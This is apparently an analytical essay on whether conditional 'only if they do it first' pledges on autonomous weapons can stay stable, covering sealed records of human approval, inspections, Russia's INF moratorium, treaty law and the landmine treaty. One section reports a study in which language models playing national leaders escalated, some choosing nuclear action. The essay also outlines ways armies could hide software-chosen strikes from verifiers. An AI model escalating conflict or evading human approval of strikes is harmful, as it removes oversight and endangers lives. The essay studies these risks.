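Wreckage shows what a weapon could do more clearly than what it did. Ukrainian intelligence has published details of the parts it found in captured V2U drones, including a small computer with an Nvidia processor suited to recognising images. Such a computer could help a drone select its own target, or only steer it towards one its pilot had already chosen. To learn more, investigators would have to recover the software and the flight record, and the owner can encrypt both. Others may also doubt the evidence, because whoever holds the only wreck could have altered it. Hoch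 identified the Freiburg bombers partly from the fittings on an unexploded bomb, but he was a historian with no stake in the war, working sixteen years after the raid.

### Sealed records of human approval

The most developed proposal is for armies to record each human decision in a way that they cannot rewrite later. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, set it out for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favour a ban. It would work like this:

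1. When an operator orders an attack, the console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A program computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time.
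4. The console sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon, which has its own record of when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes at intervals. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. If somebody questions a strike, the state hands over the record. The inspectors compute the hash again and check that it matches the one they hold.

The operator's command can have caused the shot only if the console's time is earlier than the weapon's. The code stored on the weapon also shows that it was in contact with the console. A drone that destroys itself on impact would send its data back to the control station before it hit. Altmann thinks the extra equipment would cost little, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

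The organisation would investigate strikes chosen at random or challenged by another state. It would ask for records only once they had no bearing on the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. That is too slow to deter cheating in the game-theory example with monthly rounds, where the pledge survived a detection lag of six months but not seven. The logs would be more useful to a government that had kept its pledge, because it could open the record of a disputed strike the next day.

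A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but not that the record was accurate. An officer who approved machine-chosen targets within seconds would still produce a perfect record of each one. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid such approvals by requiring commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's recognition of it, but that rule would be much stricter than the ones most armies now follow. A cheat could also leave some drones unregistered, use them without glass boxes, and deny owning them.

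Jamming is a further difficulty, because if the link fails after the pilot has chosen a target, the console may be unable to send its code to the weapon. The strike would then comply with the pledge but lack the evidence of contact, and an enemy is most likely to question strikes made under jamming. The scheme's designers wrote before such jamming was common, and Altmann says that self-destructing weapons and possible ways of cheating still need study.

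### Inspections, declarations and inquiries

An army that wants reliable autonomous weapons has to test them, and Gubrud and Altmann argue that large test programmes would be hard to hide. Their paper *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* proposes routine inspections wherever states develop, test, store or use remotely operated or nearly autonomous systems. The argument about test programmes was stronger in 2013 than it is now, because developers can do much of the testing in simulation and an army at war can test its software in combat.

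Inspectors could visit command posts and compare the number of drones with the number of trained operators. A unit with ten operators that regularly launches 300 drones at once cannot be approving every strike. But the unit could borrow operators for the day of the visit. In wartime it would probably refuse the visit, since command posts are among the first things an enemy wants to find.

Much recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, rather than autonomous targeting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance in such projects, including security features in AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Software that recognises a tank needs far less computing power to train and runs on a computer small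 enough to fit in a drone.

Verification methods that depend on people would work better for drones. Programmers, mechanics and operators would all know if an army had switched off the requirement for human approval, and a government could offer them protected ways to report it or let outsiders interview them. Baker and colleagues call these methods relatively simple but say it is unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A soldier who reported a breach to the enemy in wartime would risk a charge of treason.

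Declarations can reveal little that the owner wants to hide. The naval treaties required notice of each new ship, and governments falsified the figures. Altmann still proposes that states exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely operated weapons and allow observers at military exercises. A false declaration at least gives other governments something specific to disprove. Demonstrations have the same weakness, because foreign officers who watch a drone wait for approval learn only what its software did that day.

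A joint inquiry can also examine why something happened. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would let any party request consultations, and the treaty organisation could then investigate. Baker and colleagues note that parties can agree to treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do in practice. This would keep a violator from avoiding blame by refusing inspection, but a government in the middle of a battle may have honest reasons to keep inspectors away. An inquiry does not require a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes beforehand and confirm that a recording is authentic. Switzerland, which carried messages between Britain and Germany in 1940, could have played this role.

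### How much an alarm proves

None of these methods is certain, so a government has to decide how much to trust an alarm. Suppose it examines 1,000 suspect strikes, of which 100 are breaches, using a test that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other strikes. The test would flag 80 breaches and 45 strikes that were not breaches, so 64% of its alarms would be correct.

A government should not end a pledge on one such alarm unless waiting is very dangerous. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, with next month worth 90% of this month), lasting restraint is worth 30 and ending the pledge by mistake is worth 14, a loss of 16. If the enemy is cheating, one more month of restraint loses only 1. With a 36% chance that the alarm is false, the expected loss is 5.8 from ending the pledge now and 0.64 from waiting a month, provided a month is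 enough to settle the question. The two losses would be equal only if a month of one-sided use by the enemy did nine times as much damage as the example assumes. A breach that might decide the war could do that much damage, unlike a doubtful strike on a truck.

A second test would help if its errors had different causes from those of the first. If the jamming record indicates a breach and the wreckage does too, the chance of a real breach rises from 64% to about 97%, assuming the two tests are equally accurate. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls to 27%. But a government that requires both tests to be positive will detect only 64 of the 100 breaches.

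The 64% also assumes that one suspect strike in ten is a breach, a rate nobody would know in a real war. If the true rate were 1%, only 14% of alarms would be real, and if it were 50%, 94% would be. Two officials who differ in how much they trust the enemy could therefore each read the same alarm correctly, given their own assumptions, and recommend opposite responses.

The test is more informative about a whole campaign than about any one strike. If the enemy never cheats, 1,000 suspect strikes should produce about 50 alarms, give or take about seven. If it cheats in 10% of them, they should produce about 125, which is very unlikely to be chance. If it cheats in 1%, they should produce about 57, which could easily be chance, so an enemy who cheats rarely would escape detection. The government also has to know the test's error rate, and it could measure part of that by running the test on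 attacks by its own piloted drones.

### Russia's missile moratorium

The parties to one recent conditional pledge never agreed on whether its trigger had already occurred. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had broken it with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729 (NATO designation SSC-8). President Vladimir Putin then promised that Russia would keep missiles of the banned ranges out of each region until American ones appeared there, according to Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

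NATO thought that Russia had already deployed the missiles, and its spokeswoman told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the moratorium was "not a credible offer". American officials had reported two battalions of the missile in February 2017, according to CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*, and by 2019 they were telling allies there were four. Russia admitted that the missile existed but said the treaty had never covered it because it could not fly 500 kilometres. When Russia showed the missile to foreign officials in January 2019, Washington answered that a "static display" could not show whether it broke the treaty, according to a report on SpaceWar. That was a reasonable objection, since nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it.

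In October 2020 Russia went further and proposed that each side inspect the sites that worried it (Putin 2020, *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*). Russia wanted to check the American Aegis Ashore missile defence sites in Europe, whose launchers it thought could also fire cruise missiles. NATO could check for the 9M729 missile in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Putin still maintained that the 9M729 was legal, but he offered to keep it out of European Russia if NATO countries gave up similar missiles in Europe.

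The American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, called Russia's offer "a non-starter", according to Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles*. France, Germany and Britain acknowledged the offer without accepting or rejecting it. *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, from the Polish research institute PISM, gives detailed reasons to doubt it. The promise covered all of European Russia but the inspections covered only Kaliningrad, and PISM estimated that the missile could fly at least 2,000 kilometres, far enough to hit much of Europe from elsewhere in Russia. The launchers were mobile, and more than one type might fire the missile. Russia could also keep the missiles east of the Urals and bring them back in a crisis.

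In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss ways of showing that there were no Tomahawk cruise missiles at the Aegis Ashore sites, if Russia allowed similar checks at two missile bases of Washington's choosing. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022) sets the proposals side by side. The offer dealt with part of the Polish objection, because Russia would not have chosen the bases. A month later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States broke off the talks before any inspection took place.

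On 4 August 2025 Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. The foreign ministry blamed the movement towards "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. The United States had sent launchers able to fire Tomahawks to exercises in Denmark, the Philippines and Australia, and planned to station some in Germany. It was debatable whether sending launchers to exercises counted as deployment. Under the 2019 wording, missiles in the Philippines would have freed Russia from its pledge only in that region, but Russia dropped its restraint everywhere.

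Better evidence about the 9M729 came from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine counted 23 launches at its territory between August and October 2025 and two in 2022, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on photographs of debris, some of it stamped 9M729, which outside experts thought almost certainly genuine. Ukrainian prosecutors said that one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres before hitting a house near Lviv and killing five people. If so, Russia's claim about the missile's range was false, and public proof came more than six years after the treaty ended.

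Even this would not prove that Russia's 2022 launches broke the moratorium. A missile with the longer range could have reached Ukraine from east of the Urals. If the range was under 500 kilometres, Russia must have fired the missile from Europe. But Russia could reply that the moratorium did not cover such a missile, and that NATO had never accepted the separate offer to keep it out of European Russia.

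Inspections in 2020 would probably not have saved the moratorium for long, because Washington wanted missiles in Asia to counter China, whatever Russia did. But without an agreed initial count of the missiles, NATO had no reason to treat Russia's promise as restraint.

### The objection that verification exposes secrets

A government that let an enemy examine its targeting software would be showing the enemy how to fool it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because the access that would reassure a rival would often also let it see where to strike.

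Gubrud and Altmann propose giving inspectors only hashes, and opening a few records after the fighting has moved on. They say that a thief who stole the whole database would find "only strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times stored with them. A list of when each unit fired would show how busy it was and when it rested. Daley makes this point about AI laboratories, where a rival can combine even a narrow stream of compliance data with satellite images and other sources to work out the pace of work.

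Cryptography may reduce the exposure further. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system for tracking warheads without disclosing their locations. Each time a warhead moves, its owner publishes a sealed code for the new inventory entry, linked to the previous one so nobody can rewrite the history. The owner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that the entry obeys the treaty's rules without seeing it. Because Russia and the United States might each distrust the other's hash standard, the system combines both and stays secure as long as either one does. Perry's colleagues showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

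An army could use the same method to prove that a human approved every recorded strike in March before the weapon fired, without disclosing any target. The proof would be reliable only if the records were accurate. Perry relies on both countries already keeping accurate warhead inventories for their own safety, since a lost warhead could end up with terrorists. An army has less reason to keep accurate records of drone strikes, because a false entry would be less dangerous to it.

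Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that do not yet exist, if governments have the political will to grant it. But such access makes secrets harder to protect. Daley would let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but doubts that anyone can guarantee such limits on inspectors against a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues fall between the two. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle, but warn that states could probably get round the chip-based methods until much more research is done.

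Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley notes that each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, not a seismologist's calculation. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

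## Whether "only if they do it first" can stay stable for autonomous weapons

A government might break a pledge on autonomous targeting because cheating pays. Two governments that both want restraint might also lose it through an accident or a false report. The argument that such a pledge would be unstable rests on five premises:

1. The other side discovers a breach late or never.
2. Going first gives an advantage that no reply can undo.
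3. A malfunction looks like a deliberate breach.
4. Outsiders can set off the trigger.
5. The armed services concerned want the weapon.

A state would gain from cheating if the other side found out late and the advantage lasted. Malfunctions and outsiders would cause false alarms about violations, and officers who want the weapon would advise their government to believe these alarms.

### How strong the premises are

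Good evidence suggests that cheating would be discovered slowly, since nobody can tell from outside whether a person approved a strike. The best reason to think a pledge could survive this is that cheating rare enough to stay hidden usually brings little military benefit. An army that lets software choose its targets twice a month gains almost nothing, while one that does it every day leaves hundreds of suspect strikes for the other side to analyse. This reasoning fails if a single attack can bring a large advantage, as when an army saves its autonomous swarms for the first morning of an offensive.

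Going first is unlikely to give a lasting advantage for most uses. Matching a rival's battleship took years, but an army with drones already at the front may need only a software update to let them pick their own targets, so a side that broke the pledge might be ahead for only a few days. However, an army can respond that fast only if it has written and tested the software beforehand, and a rival who learns of this may suspect that it plans to cheat. Britain and Germany accepted a similar situation with gas, which both kept ready for retaliation.

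*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the risks of competing to build advanced AI, describes the exception, in which autonomous weapons destroy command posts, or even nuclear weapons, before the victim can use them to retaliate.

Malfunctions are a bigger problem than they were in 1939, because armies launch so many drones. If an army made 100,000 drone attacks a month and its software struck without approval in one of every 10,000, ten strikes a month would look like breaches. The parties could count every unapproved strike against the army that launched the drone, whatever the cause, and agree on how many would release the other side from its pledge. Each army would then have a reason to fix its software, and nobody would need to prove intent.

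An ally, a militia with commercial drones or a hacker could cause a strike that looks like the enemy's. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the spread of capabilities and the erosion of norms among the ways that smaller wars could make conflict between great powers more dangerous. However, a trigger permits a response without requiring one. Japan's use of gas in China gave Britain grounds to claim release from its gas pledge, which Britain did not use. An outsider can therefore give a government an excuse to leave a pledge but cannot force it to leave, so the pledge is most at risk if one of the parties is already looking for an excuse.

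Commanders have their own reasons for wanting control over targeting. A weapon that selects its own targets may attack friendly vehicles or be wasted on a wreck, and the commander has to answer for the result. These reasons are weaker under heavy jamming, when a drone that cannot choose a target may just crash. The services will probably want autonomous attacks on vehicles and radars more than on people, especially near their own troops.

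False alarms are therefore a stronger argument for instability than cheating is. The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on the terms that release a party from its pledge, which the parties can write themselves.

### A jammed drone strikes a column

Suppose two countries at war, A and B, have each promised that a person will approve every drone strike as long as the other does the same. At 14:02, B's jammer cuts the link to one of A's drones, which is searching a road behind the front. Its pilot has not chosen a target, so the drone should give up. But a recent software update has disabled that step, and at 14:06 the drone dives into a column of lorries and kills three soldiers.

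The column left its depot at 14:04, so B knows that no pilot selected it as a target. B has strong evidence that software did, but none about whether A intended this.

Suppose first that the pledge has the French wording of 1939, which would free B to take any action it considers appropriate. B's cabinet meets that evening. The air force has its own software ready and argues that A is testing B's reaction. The pledge does not require the cabinet to ask A for an explanation, and waiting seems risky because A may expect retaliation and strike first. At midnight B turns on autonomous attack along the whole front.

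A's commanders have not yet found the fault. By morning they have counted forty strikes that no person could have approved. As far as they know, B has broken the pledge, so they claim their own release from it. Two days later A's engineers trace the first strike to the update, but A has little reason to publish a finding that shows it violated the pledge first, and the pledge has no procedure for restoring restraint. Each government accuses the other of violating the pledge first, and at the start both believe it.

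Now suppose the pledge has these rules instead:

1. B must notify A through a neutral government within 24 hours, giving the time and place of the strike and the jammer's record.
2. A has three days to produce a sealed record of human approval or admit that none exists.
3. Once it has given notice, B may let its own software choose vehicles as targets in the same sector for up to ten days.
4. A joint inquiry reports within those ten days. If it finds a fault that A has fixed, B's permission ends.
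5. If A makes three unapproved strikes in a calendar month, B is free along the whole front, whatever the cause.

B sends its notice through Switzerland that night. A finds no record of approval, traces the fault on the second day, admits it and grounds every drone with the update. Whether or not B uses its ten days, both sides know that the restraint applies everywhere else and when it will resume in that sector. If A had been cheating, B could have answered in kind the next day.

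This version has drawbacks too. A has to tell its enemy that jamming made its drones attack without approval, and it loses the use of them in the middle of a war. B could respond by jamming harder to cause more accidents, since three in a month would release B everywhere. A's generals would probably want to delay the admission until they had repaired the drones. The rules work only if A expects denial to leave it worse off than honesty, so a refusal to answer should release B more widely than an admission does.

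### When machines answer machines

In both versions B's cabinet had an evening to think. If B's software had been set to respond automatically to unapproved strikes, B might in practice have been released from its pledge before any minister heard of the first strike.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which drone forces have hard-coded red lines, and one violation triggers an automatic response that violates another, until the war is global. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the danger to a flash crash, a sudden market fall caused by trading programs reacting to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. They began to recover after an exchange halted trading in one futures contract for five seconds.

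No one can pause two opposing armies at once, the way a financial exchange can halt all trading.

Suppose each automatic strike provokes 0.9 automatic replies on average. One accident then leads to about ten strikes in all before the exchange dies out. If each strike instead provokes 1.5 replies and a round takes 30 seconds, the twentieth round, ten minutes after the accident, has about 3,300 strikes. Real armies would run out of drones or targets first, but an officer who needs ten minutes to judge the first alarm would be too late to stop the escalation.

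People also lose control of escalation without software. RAND's study *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) began after a 2004 US Air Force war game escalated out of control, surprising both the players and the organizers. The study recommends making thresholds clear so that neither side crosses one unknowingly. Clear thresholds would help less with software, because the program in the scenario failed to follow a rule that its owner understood.

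Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites other studies in which language models were often more aggressive than people in military simulations. But these models are several generations old, and they were choosing national policy, which is a different task from recognising a lorry. The results are a good reason not to let a language model decide whether a pledge has ended, but they are weak evidence about the software in a drone.

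The danger also depends on whether a war has already begun. If it has, drones that automatically retaliate for an unapproved strike might hit only targets their army was already attacking. Automatic retaliation would do more harm on a tense border, where the first exchange could start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could interact to cause escalation without any AI deciding to start a conflict.

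A pledge can reduce the risk by requiring a named minister or commander to declare that the trigger has occurred, and by forbidding software to widen the fighting in response to a suspected breach. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles would need an exemption. The rule would delay some justified replies, though in the earlier example a month of one-sided restraint did far less harm than ending the pledge by mistake. Compliance would also be hard to check, since neither side can inspect the other's settings.

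### What a breach can lawfully release

If the pledge is only a political promise, a breach frees the victim to do only what the laws of war already allow. B could use autonomous weapons against A's lorries without special justification, because no treaty forbids these weapons, but it could not use them against A's villages. The French release of 1939 allowed "any action", which is more than most governments could lawfully take now.

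Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how parties may respond to a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, the victim may end or suspend it. If it has more, a specially affected party may suspend it only in its relations with the violator. Any party except the violator may suspend it entirely if one state's breach radically changes everyone's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. The definition of material breach depends on the importance of the provision and does not mention intent, so one faulty drone might arguably satisfy it.

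Article 60(5) bars parties from using another state's breach as a reason to suspend provisions that protect "the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character. Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, considers the landmine treaty's core provisions "clearly of a humanitarian character" in *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. Robert Kolb of the University of Geneva is more cautious in the institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He thinks Article 60(5) would probably prevent suspension, but describes the treaty as primarily a disarmament treaty.

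A ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks more humanitarian than a limit on weapons that target tanks, so a breach might release parties from the limit on tanks while leaving the ban on targeting people in force. That ban is also the closest to a bright line. Drafters who wanted it to be conditional would have to say so in the treaty, which Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows because a treaty's own provisions on breach take priority. They would also have to replace the default procedure in Article 65, which gives other parties at least three months to object except in cases of special urgency.

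The law on reprisals applies when the victim of a violation wants to respond with an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an online reference work, lists the conditions that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set in 2000. A reprisal must be a last resort after a warning, be decided at the highest political or military level, be proportionate, and stop when the violation stops. The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands.

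In 2007 the same tribunal rejected Milan Martić's defence that rocket attacks on Zagreb, which killed seven people and wounded more than 200, were lawful retaliation. It held that customary law also forbids reprisals against civilians in combat zones. The United States, however, has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that forbids such reprisals, and has argued that the ban removes a deterrent that protects civilians.

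*Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* notes the objections that reprisals tend to hurt people who had nothing to do with the original violation and often fail to stop it.

When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it reserved a limited right of reprisal that comes close to a proportionate release. The right arises only after serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or other protected targets. Britain must first give a formal warning that the enemy ignores, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. The response must not be disproportionate or continue after the violations end. A pledge on autonomous weapons could copy nearly all of this, though requiring the breach to be deliberate would bring back the problem of proving intent.

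### Clauses and their costs

An evidence standard stops a government from ending the pledge over one doubtful strike. The standard can be a set number of strikes. Suppose random faults cause each of two armies to make an average of one unapproved strike every four months. A pledge that ends at the first such strike by either army has about one chance in 400 of lasting a year. A pledge that ends only when the same army makes three in a calendar month has a 95% chance. If each army averages one a month, that chance falls to 13%, so the threshold has to fit the size of the forces.

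The calculation assumes that faults are independent, but one bad update could cause twenty strikes in a night. The parties could count those as one strike if the owner admits the fault and grounds the drones. The drawback is that a cheat can make two strikes a month unpunished, though these gain it little unless they hit something irreplaceable. A numerical standard also does not settle who does the counting. In 1938 the United States invoked an article of the naval treaty although its secretary of state doubted that the evidence met the article's condition.

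A waiting period gives the accused side time to explain. The three months in the naval treaty of 1936 suited battleships, but an army would not accept three months of one-sided drone attacks. Even three days could be too long during a breakthrough. The parties can limit the damage by letting the victim respond locally at once and requiring it to wait only before a wider response.

Limiting the victim of a breach to a matching response keeps one incident from ending the whole pledge, but it deters less when some breaches go undetected. Matching is also hard to define. The naval powers disagreed in 1936 over whether submarines could match destroyers, and two armies could argue over whether a strike on a fuel lorry equals a strike on a gun. It would be easier to limit the response by place, type of target and duration than to compare damage.

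If a breach releases the other side from the pledge only in the theatre where it happened, the pledge can survive elsewhere, for example at sea after it fails on land. This weakens deterrence, because a cheat can choose the theatre where it gains most and the victim gains least from replying. Russia's missile moratorium was formally regional, but Russia ended it everywhere at once. A regional limit would also be hard to apply to software, since the same drones and programs may be used on every front.

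Expiry and renewal would let the parties change the definitions as the weapons change. But a fixed end date removes the incentive to keep the pledge in its last months, because a party that broke it would have little future restraint left to lose. Renewal also gives each side a regular chance to demand better terms. Renewing the pledge automatically unless a party gives six months' notice reduces both problems. The parties would have to decide whether the pledge could expire during a war. If it could, each side would have a reason to prepare for that date, and if it could not, a government might refuse to join.

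The last design combines an unconditional core of rules with conditional limits. The core would forbid attacks on civilians and any machine decision to launch nuclear weapons, whatever the enemy did. The conditional limits would cover weapons that attack vehicles, radars and perhaps soldiers. A breach of these limits would not release anyone from the core, so the parties would still share some rules from which to rebuild.

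The civilian part adds little to existing law, but the nuclear part could matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that faster military AI leaves less time to decide in a crisis, which could tempt governments to delegate the launch decision to AI. Several nuclear powers have given assurances against this, but the paper expresses less confidence about all of them. Making this promise conditional would add nothing to it, as with the American and Chinese statement of 2024.

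Soldiers are the difficult case. If the unconditional core also forbade autonomous weapons to target soldiers, an army whose enemy ignored the ban would be barred from responding in kind. If the ban were conditional, one breach could make such attacks legal for both sides.

### The landmine treaty as an alternative

Many campaigners want to make the whole limit unconditional and rely on stigma to enforce it. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 did this for anti-personnel mines. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, even against an enemy that does. Russia, China and the United States have not joined.

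According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026, which were the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The three Baltic states, Finland and Poland had all left by 20 February 2026. Finland gave notice in July 2025, citing its "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" (Finland's Foreign Ministry, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Russia had attacked none of the five, and it could not have broken the treaty because it had never joined. They left because they feared a future war in which only one side would have mines.

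Ukraine was already at war with Russia. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry's complaint that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". But under Article 20 of the convention, a state engaged in an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the other members that it was suspending the convention, although it has no suspension clause.

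Most legal opinion is against Ukraine. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that the words "under any circumstances" rule out suspension in wartime. Hollis adds that the negotiators foresaw that war would tempt states to leave and wrote Article 20 to stop them. Kolb thinks Ukraine might argue a fundamental change of circumstances, but notes that no international tribunal has ever accepted that argument under the Vienna Convention. In December 2025 the members met in Geneva, declared that the treaty does not allow suspension, and asked Ukraine to engage further. Hollis had predicted that they would be reluctant to go beyond condemnation.

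The rule against withdrawing during a war therefore kept Ukraine legally bound by the treaty but did little to change its policy. Kolb worries that states may now avoid such treaties for fear of ending up at the same disadvantage. The rule also gave Russia's other neighbours a reason to withdraw while they were still at peace.

Stigma did have some effect. About 160 states remain in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The United States never joined but, by Abramson's account, used such mines only once in the years that followed, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped producing them and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. This is good evidence that an unconditional ban can influence states that never sign it, but the influence may not last. In December 2025 Hegseth ordered a new policy that allows American commanders to use mines anywhere in the world.

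Finland joined the Ottawa Treaty in 2012 and destroyed more than a million anti-personnel mines, so after leaving the treaty it had to start producing them again. Under a conditional pledge, it would probably have kept its mines in reserve. When a country has to rebuild destroyed stocks, its neighbours have time to notice a change of policy. No ban on autonomous targeting could provide that delay, because an army can copy the forbidden software back onto its drones in a day. An unconditional ban would therefore have less practical advantage over a conditional pledge for autonomous targeting than it did for mines.

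The military stakes are also higher for autonomous weapons than for landmines. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues that mines add only marginally to a defence and that legal alternatives exist. If that is right, five governments left an unconditional ban over a weapon of little military value. They would have more reason to leave a ban on weapons that can keep attacking after jamming has cut every radio link.

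Autonomous weapons may also provoke less public revulsion than mines. Mines kill farmers and children years after a war ends, and mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect too late to explain that figure. An autonomous drone may leave an unexploded warhead behind when its battery runs out, but it can no longer select targets.

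Robert in den Bosch, chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, said in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed (Le Poidevin 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). If Russia and the United States stayed out, such a treaty would have the landmine treaty's weakness from the start. Its drafters could let members declare in peacetime that some limits do not apply toward a named outsider. Finland could then keep its promises to the other members while preparing to answer Russia in kind. But every member near Russia would probably make the same declaration, so the treaty would limit autonomous weapons least where war is most likely.
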